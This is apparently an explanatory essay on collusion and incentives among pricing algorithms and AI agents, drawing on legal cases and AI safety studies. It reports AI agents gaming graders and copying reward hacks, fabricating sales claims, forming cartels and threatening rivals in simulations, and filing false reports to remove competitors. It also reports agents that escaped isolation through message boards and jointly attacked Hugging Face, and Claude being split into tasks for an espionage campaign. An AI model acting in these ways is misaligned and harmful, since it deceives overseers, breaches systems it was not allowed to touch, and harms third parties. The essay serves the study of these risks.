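In the second trading mechanism, no trader threatens another. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that pricing software can also raise prices without threats, even when a seller's program learns well.

In one model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" program, one that in the long run earns at least about as much as the best single price would have earned. The second seller knows this and picks a fixed pattern of prices that doesn't depend on what the first seller does, so the pattern can't contain a threat. Yet if the second seller chooses the pattern that earns it the most, or even one that earns no less than pricing at random, prices end up close to the monopoly level.

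Some proposals define illegal collusion by its threats. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that the law should look for strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones, rather than for high prices themselves. Such a test would miss Arunachaleswaran's sellers and the "stupid" traders. It might also wrongly flag the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined, which respond with a price war to a price cut but also to a price rise.

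Other design choices can lower prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes earlier work in which programs that learned only from the prices they had tried kept prices near the monopoly level. Prices were competitive when the programs also estimated what they would have earned at other prices. A regulator could in principle require the second kind of program, but would need to inspect the software or audit its behavior.

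### Why American law asks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against price fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. All three imply an understanding between at least two parties. A seller who decides alone to match a competitor's price does not break this law, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

There is also a practical reason for the rule. A court can order competitors to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. Prices also move together for innocent reasons, such as a rise in the price of crude oil.

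Since conspirators rarely write their agreement down, courts let plaintiffs prove it indirectly. Parallel prices alone are not enough, so the plaintiff also needs "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Common ones are a motive to conspire, private exchanges of information, and conduct that would make no sense for a seller acting alone. A jury might infer an agreement if two petrol stations raise their prices while their tanks are full and sales are falling, and their owners had dinner together the night before.

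Plus factors work less well for learning programs. Two programs that never communicate leave no evidence of a meeting for investigators to find. Conduct that makes no sense for one seller may also only mean that a program has learned badly. Most of the pairs in the 2026 audit passed up profitable price cuts, and investigators could mistake that for keeping to a cartel's prices.

*Learning to Charge More* notes that every algorithmic pricing case in US courts so far has rested on an alleged agreement. The most important ones concern RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords.

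### RealPage and the sharing of private data

In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private information about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. The landlords don't have to communicate with each other, because each has an agreement with RealPage. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes. The rim, an understanding among the landlords themselves, is difficult to prove.

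In a separate lawsuit by renters, a federal judge in Tennessee found in December 2023 that they had plausibly alleged an agreement among landlords. The judge found it most persuasive that each landlord had given RealPage private data knowing that it required the same from competing landlords. A landlord who did that expected something in return from the others, even without speaking to them.

In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims by guests of Las Vegas hotels, who complained that competing hotels used the same pricing software. The guests did not allege on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other or that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The court held that buying the same software from the same company did not by itself restrain trade.

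The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. It would stop the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and allow it to train on such data only once the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

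The 12-month delay resembles the delay in the petrol example, because a rent cut today would take a year to affect the private data behind a competitor's recommendations. Keppo and colleagues found that prices rose by 7% instead of 22% when data was unequal, which they see as support for the theory behind the government's case. But the settlement does not restrict the use of public data, and the only information the sellers in Fish's experiment had about each other was prices that any shopper could see.

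### State laws on shared software

New York was one of two states that went further in October 2025. It banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several owners. The law, which took effect that December, treats such use as an illegal agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with each other. It makes no exception for public data. RealPage sued in November to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

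California's law, AB 325, took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry, not just housing. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Using one as part of a conspiracy is illegal, and so is pressuring someone else to adopt the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

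Not every state agreed. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

These laws deal mainly with shared software, which is easier to find than a tacit understanding. If two Californian shops both used GPT-5.2 to set prices, and each gave it the other's public prices, they might well be using a common pricing algorithm, though they would not be if they used different models. Even with the same model, they would probably not have broken AB 325 if neither had conspired with or pressured anyone, however high their prices went.

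Federal prosecutors have suggested that ignorance of how pricing software works will be a weak excuse if they otherwise have a case against a firm. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, the Justice Department official Daniel Glad told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was talking about how well firms understand their own software, and a firm could understand its software perfectly without having made any agreement.

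## AI agents competing for the same reward

Programs that match each other's prices earn money for their owners. Many other AI agents work only for a score, such as the number of tests their code passes or votes their posts attract. A score can act as an incentive pool when many agents try to earn it and a harmful act would raise it. A developer usually funds the reward and chooses the target, the agents act, and a program or an audience judges the result.

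Training adjusts a model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. During a test the model no longer changes, so a high score gives the agent nothing, but the agent may still pursue one because training favoured behaviour that pursued high scores. The payment W in the participation condition is therefore partly metaphorical for AI agents, and the expected punishment is even more so.

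Agents that want the same reward are rivals only if one agent getting it prevents the others from getting it. Two sellers who want the same customer are rivals, but any number of agents can pass the same test. Agents taking a test can therefore share a trick for fooling the grader without hurting their own chances, while a seller who finds a trick for winning the customer would rather keep it secret.

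### Winning customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, each chose one, and the researchers trained the writing model on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant, the writing model also learned to predict what each reader had thought of the two versions.

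The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the readers saw only the two messages, so a message with an invented selling point could beat an honest one. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

These are the results for the variant that included the readers' thoughts:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
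|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In Llama's sales pitches, they rose only from about 23 to 27. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for an audience doesn't always reward deception. Both models used more populist language in their campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in their posts.

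The "bargain" in the title of El and Zou's paper is more success in exchange for more deception, but Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive and hardly more successful. The abstract also makes the exchange look neater than it was, because for sales and elections it pairs a gain from one model or training method with a rise in misconduct from another.

Human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the ones it wrote before training in 520 of 925 comparisons. The training therefore made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to simulated customers, though this doesn't show that the false claims caused the improvement.

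If several firms trained their sales models this way, they could all become less honest without any contact between them. A firm that kept to plain descriptions would risk losing customers to the others.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how Anthropic's commercial model Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out both kinds of training.

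### What an accepted cheat tells other agents

Agents that work in a team can usually see each other's results, and this may be enough to spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in advance, on six commercial models. The experiments used about 12,400 separate agents, or 20,111 if an agent is counted again in each round.

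Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

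When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's code from the previous round, marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't.

In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated. Telling agents how to earn the reward was therefore enough to start the cheating, even with no example to copy.

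Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid did not assign agents to these groups, and cheating may have been easier on the problems where another agent had already cheated successfully.

The experiments in which Vaid planted the cheat are better evidence. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rate rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's starting rate of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, presumably because the agents in these experiments knew how acceptance worked.

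In the participation condition, an accepted cheat shows that cheating works, which raises p₁, and suggests that nobody punishes it, which lowers q. It also supplies a method, which lowers C. Vaid tried to separate these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

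So approval matters, but most agents copied a cheat even after reading that its author had been caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to. One explanation is that the cheat was the only working example of code that passed the faulty test. But an anonymous snippet of cheating code, with no sign of approval, had a smaller effect on agents working alone, raising the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

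None of these agents needed a proposal to cooperate, and adding one made little difference in Vaid's experiment. When the cheating agent also recommended its approach in a team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing.

An honest agent's warning in the chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut this to 18 of 84. But warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat. In a later experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the file marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that approval does not come before the warning.

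The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. Of the planted agents, one always cheated and 64 were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

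Imitation may not explain all of that gap. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. None of the 3,055 agents working on the other problem in the network experiment cheated, so cheating seems to depend heavily on the task.

The agents' behavior also depends on the model. All the agents in the networks were copies of Luna. Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5 only in smaller experiments, where it never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

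### Notes on a stranger's wiki

Vaid supplied the file that the agents read, but in at least one real case, agents themselves found a shared place to write. Between May 24 and July 2, 2026, agents taking a timed research test at OpenAI wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers.

*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs the episode from 14,591 saved edits and estimates that about 876 separate runs of the test took part. As agents worked through a chain of questions, they reported their progress and sometimes shared answers. Runs of the same chain started up to 16 hours apart, so agents that started late could read about questions before reaching them. The first report about a question appeared a median of 3.4 hours before a later group reached it.

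Researchers call coordination through marks in a shared environment "stigmergy", a term first used to describe termite behavior. The wiki falls between Vaid's shared file and a conversation. An agent that posts an answer intends others to read it, unlike a programmer whose colleagues happen to see some code, but it doesn't need to know who its readers are or get a reply.

It is unclear whether any of this helped. Lütje could follow the progress of 510 groups of runs and found no robust link between coordinating and getting further. The archive contains no grades, so a link with correct answers could still exist. The agents also don't seem to have received any feedback on their answers, which would mean they were working together for a reward they could not observe.

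It isn't clear how the coordination spread either. The agents settled on common formats within a day. They may have copied one another, but copies of one model with the same instructions could also have arrived at similar formats separately. Among the newcomers that later adopted a common marker, 40% had first requested other pages that contained it, compared with 32% of those that never adopted it. Lütje withdrew an earlier claim that the marker had spread from reader to reader.

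OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an OpenAI agent would usually leave a note of this kind for itself, as extra memory. Other agents then found the note and realised that they could use the same place to collaborate. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated, using public code repositories, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

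### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate from one another.

Some agents found they could leave messages in a storage system for software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained some private data.

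METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

### What the scoring explains

Most agents that used the board could not earn the score honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

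Agents also set up new message boards after OpenAI erased the old one. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to an earlier message board but decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 6, OpenAI rebuilt the storage system after an outage, and the rebuild wiped the messages. It restarted the tests the next day. On July 8, agents set up two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the larger one did not know about the other.

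The same situation led more than one agent to the idea, so no agent had to spread it. Their training was part of that situation. OpenAI believes the models learned to seek out other agents from exercises in which it had allowed them to work together.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check this.

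The agents spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked, and the attack earned them no points. They had misunderstood the rules, as had the traders who expected a payout from Khamenei's death.

METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. The system labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, 25 as doing work another agent had assigned, and 21 as trying to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

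### What the messages explain

Those labels suggest that the score mattered more than loyalty or obedience, but they don't show where the agents got the idea that Hugging Face held the answer. METR found that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them. They had read on the board that others were making progress.

The timing also suggests that the messages led agents to join the attack. On the morning of July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one of them posted a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and participation rose to more than 90% within hours, although the scoring had not changed. A different agent later gained control of a server, and others divided up the work of extending the attack.

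OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated because the attack could do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. By then the agents were assigning tasks and vetoing each other's plans, which is explicit collusion.

The behavior hardest to explain by the score is that some agents gave up their own chance of passing. The group wanted to test tricks that could ruin the run of whichever agent tried them, so it looked for volunteers. Many agents had already seen a calculated flag and wrongly believed that this would disqualify them, so they thought they had less to lose by volunteering. One agent still had a large budget left and hesitated, but others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero".

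The participation condition does not predict even small sacrifices, because they earn the agent nothing. METR also saw no free-riding, although the condition predicts it when a discovery helps everyone.

At least one agent behaved as the condition predicts. It had invented a way to report back on the grader after submitting its work, and other agents tried this method at some risk to themselves. When its own turn came, the agent estimated that its version might have a 20% chance of spoiling its result and less than a 5% chance of helping. It removed that version minutes before submitting.

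Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that the public evidence cannot show that the volunteers cared about their peers. An agent might value the group's success for its own sake, or it might help copies of itself only because they happen to want the same thing. Similar agents may also find it easier to coordinate, whatever their motives.

Perrault and Wilder propose experiments in which these explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a researcher could arrange the rewards so that the agent loses reward when a copy of it succeeds. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping, while one that helps because of shared goals should stop. In their simulations, different models seemed to cooperate for different reasons, and describing the task differently could change the behaviour dramatically. Nobody outside OpenAI can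 run such a test on the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI has told METR that its own researchers can't use the model either.

Most likely, the agents wanted to cheat and kept trying because of the score, and hundreds of them attacked the same company on the same day because of the messages. Without the board, many would probably have cheated separately and on a smaller scale. OpenAI found agents cheating in this way in its training runs, including one that broke into its testing interface to copy the software it was supposed to recreate.

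The scoring incentive can also be much weaker than it was in this test. OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

### Asking agents to report each other

A few agents on the board refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical". Most of the refusals OpenAI describes did not stop other agents. A developer might therefore want agents to report violations as well as avoid them.

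*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes three simulations in which agents competed to attract votes for marketing posts, win users for a chatbot or catch fish in a shared lake. All the agents had rules to follow, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest scheme, any report removed the reported agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

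Half of the agents were likely to misbehave. In one version, the researchers had trained these agents on bad medical advice or insecure code, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. They broke the rules more often than the other agents, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they filed many false reports against competitors. In those two simulations, the scheme removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones.

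Agents got no direct reward for reporting, but removing a rival left more for everyone else. If 16 agents share 64 votes a round, each gets four on average. If a false report removes one of them, the other 15 get about 4.27 each. The gain is small, but an agent loses nothing by reporting, so reporting satisfies the participation condition. Nobody had trained the agents to do this, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors.

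In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. A rival that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so an agent gains more by removing a real offender than by removing somebody at random. But agents that the researchers had simply told to win at all costs filed many false reports there too.

Ye and Steinhardt then penalized false reports. Their better schemes keep a running estimate of each agent's reliability and lower it by larger amounts for repeated false reports. The best scheme wrongly removed honest agents half as often as the simple one and caught the same share of dishonest agents, but no scheme was best in every setting.

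Peer reporting would probably have been less effective at OpenAI. An agent taking a test that everyone can pass gains nothing when a peer is removed, and may lose a source of help. The developer could reward accurate reports instead, but agents might then encourage violations to report them, much as people in Hanoi bred rats to collect the bounty on their tails.

Agents may also prefer to collude with a rival. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in competitive games a secret tool, either a private channel or hints to share with one partner, and told them this would be unfair to the other players. The tool worked only if the partner also agreed, so using it was explicit collusion. Ten of the 12 models accepted the tool at least 98% of the time.

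The other two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every such offer. When the researchers described the same tools in neutral terms, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%.

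## Harmful projects split into tasks that look harmless

Like Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the secret tools, people will do things under one description that they would refuse under another. An organiser who wants to cause harm can exploit this by dividing the project into jobs that look harmless and telling each person about only one. As far as the contributors know, they are earning money for something else, so they are not responding to a reward for the harm.

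### Two women at Kuala Lumpur airport

In February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared a liquid on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader. The liquid contained VX, a banned nerve agent, and killed him. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said somebody had paid them to take part in what they thought was a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors charged them with murder, alleging that they had acted with four North Korean agents who left the country shortly after Kim's death, according to DW.

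In August 2018 the trial judge ruled that the women had a case to answer. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) notes that this was not an acquittal. AP's *Indonesian woman freed 2 years after killing of Kim Jong Nam* reports that Indonesia had lobbied repeatedly for her release, while Vietnam had pushed less hard for Doan.

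Three weeks later, prosecutors replaced the murder charge against Doan with one of "causing hurt by dangerous weapons". She pleaded guilty and received three years and four months, including time already spent in custody, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019). She went free in May, and NDTV describes her as the only person convicted over the killing.

No court reached a final decision on whether the women contributed unwittingly, as they said, or had agreed to take part in a murder, as prosecutors alleged. The Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributes the end of the murder case to backroom negotiations between governments. Doan's plea doesn't settle the question, because anyone facing a possible death sentence would be tempted by a lesser charge that meant going home within weeks.

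### Why an organiser might prefer ignorant helpers

People who believe a job is legal will do it for less money, because they count only the effort, C, in the participation condition. People who know about the harm also want enough to cover the expected punishment, q × F.

Suppose delivering a package takes $20 worth of effort. A courier who knows the package will be used in a crime, and sees a 5% chance of losing $100,000, will want more than $5,020. A courier who thinks it contains brochures will deliver it for $25. The organiser can't safely offer the second courier much more than that, because high pay for an easy job makes people wonder what the job is for.

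A helper who doesn't know the plan can't tell the police much, but is also less useful. A courier, for example, can't adapt the plan when something goes wrong, and might ruin it by innocently mentioning the job to a friend. The organiser therefore has to do all the planning and combine the results, which is a lot of work for one person.

### Arson for Russia in east London

European governments have blamed Russia for a series of fires and other sabotage carried out by paid local people, often recruited online. A case in London shows that such recruits may know quite a lot.

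On March 20, 2024, a fire caused £1.3 million of damage at industrial units in Leyton, east London, including a warehouse that supplied aid to Ukraine, according to BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*. 6KBW College Hill's *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes* reports that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, recruited Dylan Earl, who enlisted Jake Reeves, who found three men to carry out the attack. In Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the judge observed that the operation had put no Russian national at risk of discovery or capture.

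Earl and Reeves admitted aggravated arson and offences under the National Security Act. The court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and Reeves to 12. Earl had joined pro-Russian propaganda channels and told Wagner operatives he was ready for a series of "missions", though the court heard that his motive was "simple and ugly greed", according to Euromaidan Press' *Six Britons get up to 23 years for Russia’s Wagner Group arson*.

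The men at the end of the chain may have known much less about the client, but splitting up the work couldn't make arson look harmless to them. The judge also found that the attack had a "terrorist connection" whether or not the perpetrators were aware of it. Such a finding can lengthen a sentence, so ignorance of the client was only a limited defence.

Each recruiter had to reach an agreement with the next person, so this was explicit collusion, even if the men at one end of the chain had never heard of those at the other. The women in Kuala Lumpur said they had agreed only to a prank.

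### An espionage campaign carried out by AI agents

Decomposed misuse means pursuing a harmful aim through separate requests or tasks that each look harmless. It is easier with AI agents than with people because an organiser can start as many agents as needed and give each a single task. As Anderson explains, research on groups of AI agents has found that models or answers that are safe on their own can be combined to cause harm.

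Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

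The group's software divided the work among many copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also lied about who they were and why they wanted the work done. Without this cover story, which served the same purpose as the television prank, some of the tasks would have looked suspicious.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the total time was at most about 14% in both examples.

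But in those few minutes, people decided whether to launch an attack and what data to take, and they had already chosen the targets. They did little of the work but made the decisions that matter most for responsibility.

The 80 to 90% figure may also be too high. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so it would have missed anything the group did by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic didn't name the victims, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check. Claude was also less effective than the figure suggests. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

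Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work and stole login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

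Anthropic says it selected its most notable cases, so the cases don't show how common such attacks are. The spread has also been mainly in automation, which doesn't always require deception, because an attacker doesn't need to hide the purpose from a model that refuses nothing.

### AI agents that hire people

AI agents can also give tasks to people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people and AI agents post paid jobs, including physical ones. By December, the site was advertising more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

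The jobs are much scarcer. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. This looks automated, but a person with a simple script could do the same, so it doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to hire anyone. Workers had even less evidence of whether an AI agent was hiring, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software channels.

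Some listings were plainly for wrongdoing, such as creating email accounts in bulk or, for $60 an hour, posing as someone else in job interviews. Few applicants for the interview job could have been unaware of the deception, since the advertisement called for "discretion and confidentiality at all times".

Other listings that the researchers counted as security risks seem innocent. They put 12 listings in a category called reconnaissance and verification, but seven of those asked people to phone a public library, in at least one case to confirm its opening hours. They also flagged an agent's request for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the advertisement, which calls the man "my human David".

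A harmless-looking job is evidence of a harmful project only if something connects it to the project's other tasks, and nothing in these listings does. Mehta and Deshkumar could correctly reply that splitting up a harmful project would produce errands like these, but that reasoning would make every errand suspicious.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so this result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on new ones. The rules are based on signs such as requests to create accounts, and would probably miss a request to photograph a building.

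The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, and requesters had filled fewer than 3% of them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set of listings from May 31. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 genuine task listings. Only 72 of the 779 carried a label linking the poster to an agent or bot, and those came from 20 displayed names. The labels don't prove that an AI acted independently. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

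Much of the completed work seems to have been publicity. Futurism found that the site's typical job had become holding up a sign in public, and that human handlers were behind at least one of the agents. *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, from The Decoder, reports that a WIRED reporter offered himself for hire and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials for an AI startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

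The clearest harm so far is to the workers. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed in February, 35 had no filled places on record. Some requesters may be taking work without paying, though others may have closed listings that nobody had filled.

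Neither study documents an AI agent that carried out a serious crime by hiring strangers. If an agent did this, the strangers would probably be easier to find than the organiser. Almost a third of the listings in YeckehZaare's study asked workers to prove their identity, while whoever posted a listing could use any name.

### Innocent agents and wilful blindness

Suppose a poisoner gives a nurse a bottle of poison and tells her it is medicine. She gives it to a patient, who dies. English law treats the poisoner as the killer. The nurse is an "innocent agent" and not a murderer, because she lacked the guilty mind that murder requires.

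Someone who knowingly helps with a crime is an accessory, and a court can punish an accessory as if they had committed the crime themselves. The help can be slight. Krook cites a 1997 case in which the court considered a hypothetical husband who replies "oh goody" when a man says he is going to kill the husband's wife. That reply would be enough encouragement for the husband to share the killer's guilt.

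This gives people a reason not to ask questions, so many legal systems also have a doctrine of wilful blindness. In the version the US Supreme Court set out in 2011, a person counts as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Forgetting to ask is not enough. A courier who accepts $2,000 to carry a sealed suitcase, thinks it very likely contains drugs and deliberately avoids looking would meet both conditions, while the courier who accepts $25 to deliver brochures meets neither.

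The law generally holds people responsible if they agree to the harm or knowingly contribute to it. It excuses people who contribute unknowingly from crimes that require a guilty mind. People who suspect the harm can be held responsible under the doctrine of wilful blindness, but only if their suspicion is strong.

An organiser can exploit that limit by making the tasks smaller. If ten people each see a tenth of a plan, perhaps none of them will think a crime is highly probable, and a court does not add their suspicions together. But the organiser is still responsible for what all ten innocent agents did, so splitting the work concentrates the responsibility on him.

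The person who hires the others is often the hardest to catch. The four North Koreans left Malaysia, and Wagner's recruiters never had to enter Britain. The doctrine applied to the right people in both cases, but the defendants in court were the people they had hired.

Moral responsibility can go further than the criminal law. It seems fair to blame people more when they could easily have asked what a job was for, and when the harm they risked was serious. A person can also knowingly do a smaller wrong without knowing about a grave harm. Even if the television show had been real, smearing a liquid on a stranger's face without his consent would have been an assault, so on the women's own account they were responsible for the assault, though not for a murder.

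### When the organiser is an AI agent

If a person tells an AI agent to arrange a crime and the agent hires people to help, the law can treat the agent as a tool. The user intended the crime and is its principal. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses a classification that separates crimes "with" AI from crimes "by" AI, in which the system acts on its own. The espionage campaign was a crime with AI, because people chose the victims. An example of a crime by AI is an AI agent's purchase of illegal goods online about a decade ago.

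The harder case is a crime that no person intended. In *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, Krook imagines a user who asks an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the AI agent sets up a pyramid scheme. If it had hired people who didn't know about the scheme, they would be innocent agents in law. A court would look for a guilty principal behind them, but the user did not intend the crime and the AI is not a legal person that can be convicted. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

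Krook assesses 20 combinations of actor and scenario under existing law. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, only one, in which a user deliberately gets past a model's safeguards to commit a crime, leads directly to criminal liability. Ten depend on what the person knew, suspected or recklessly ignored, and nine lead to no liability. These counts don't measure how large the liability gap is in practice, since some combinations may be much more common than others.

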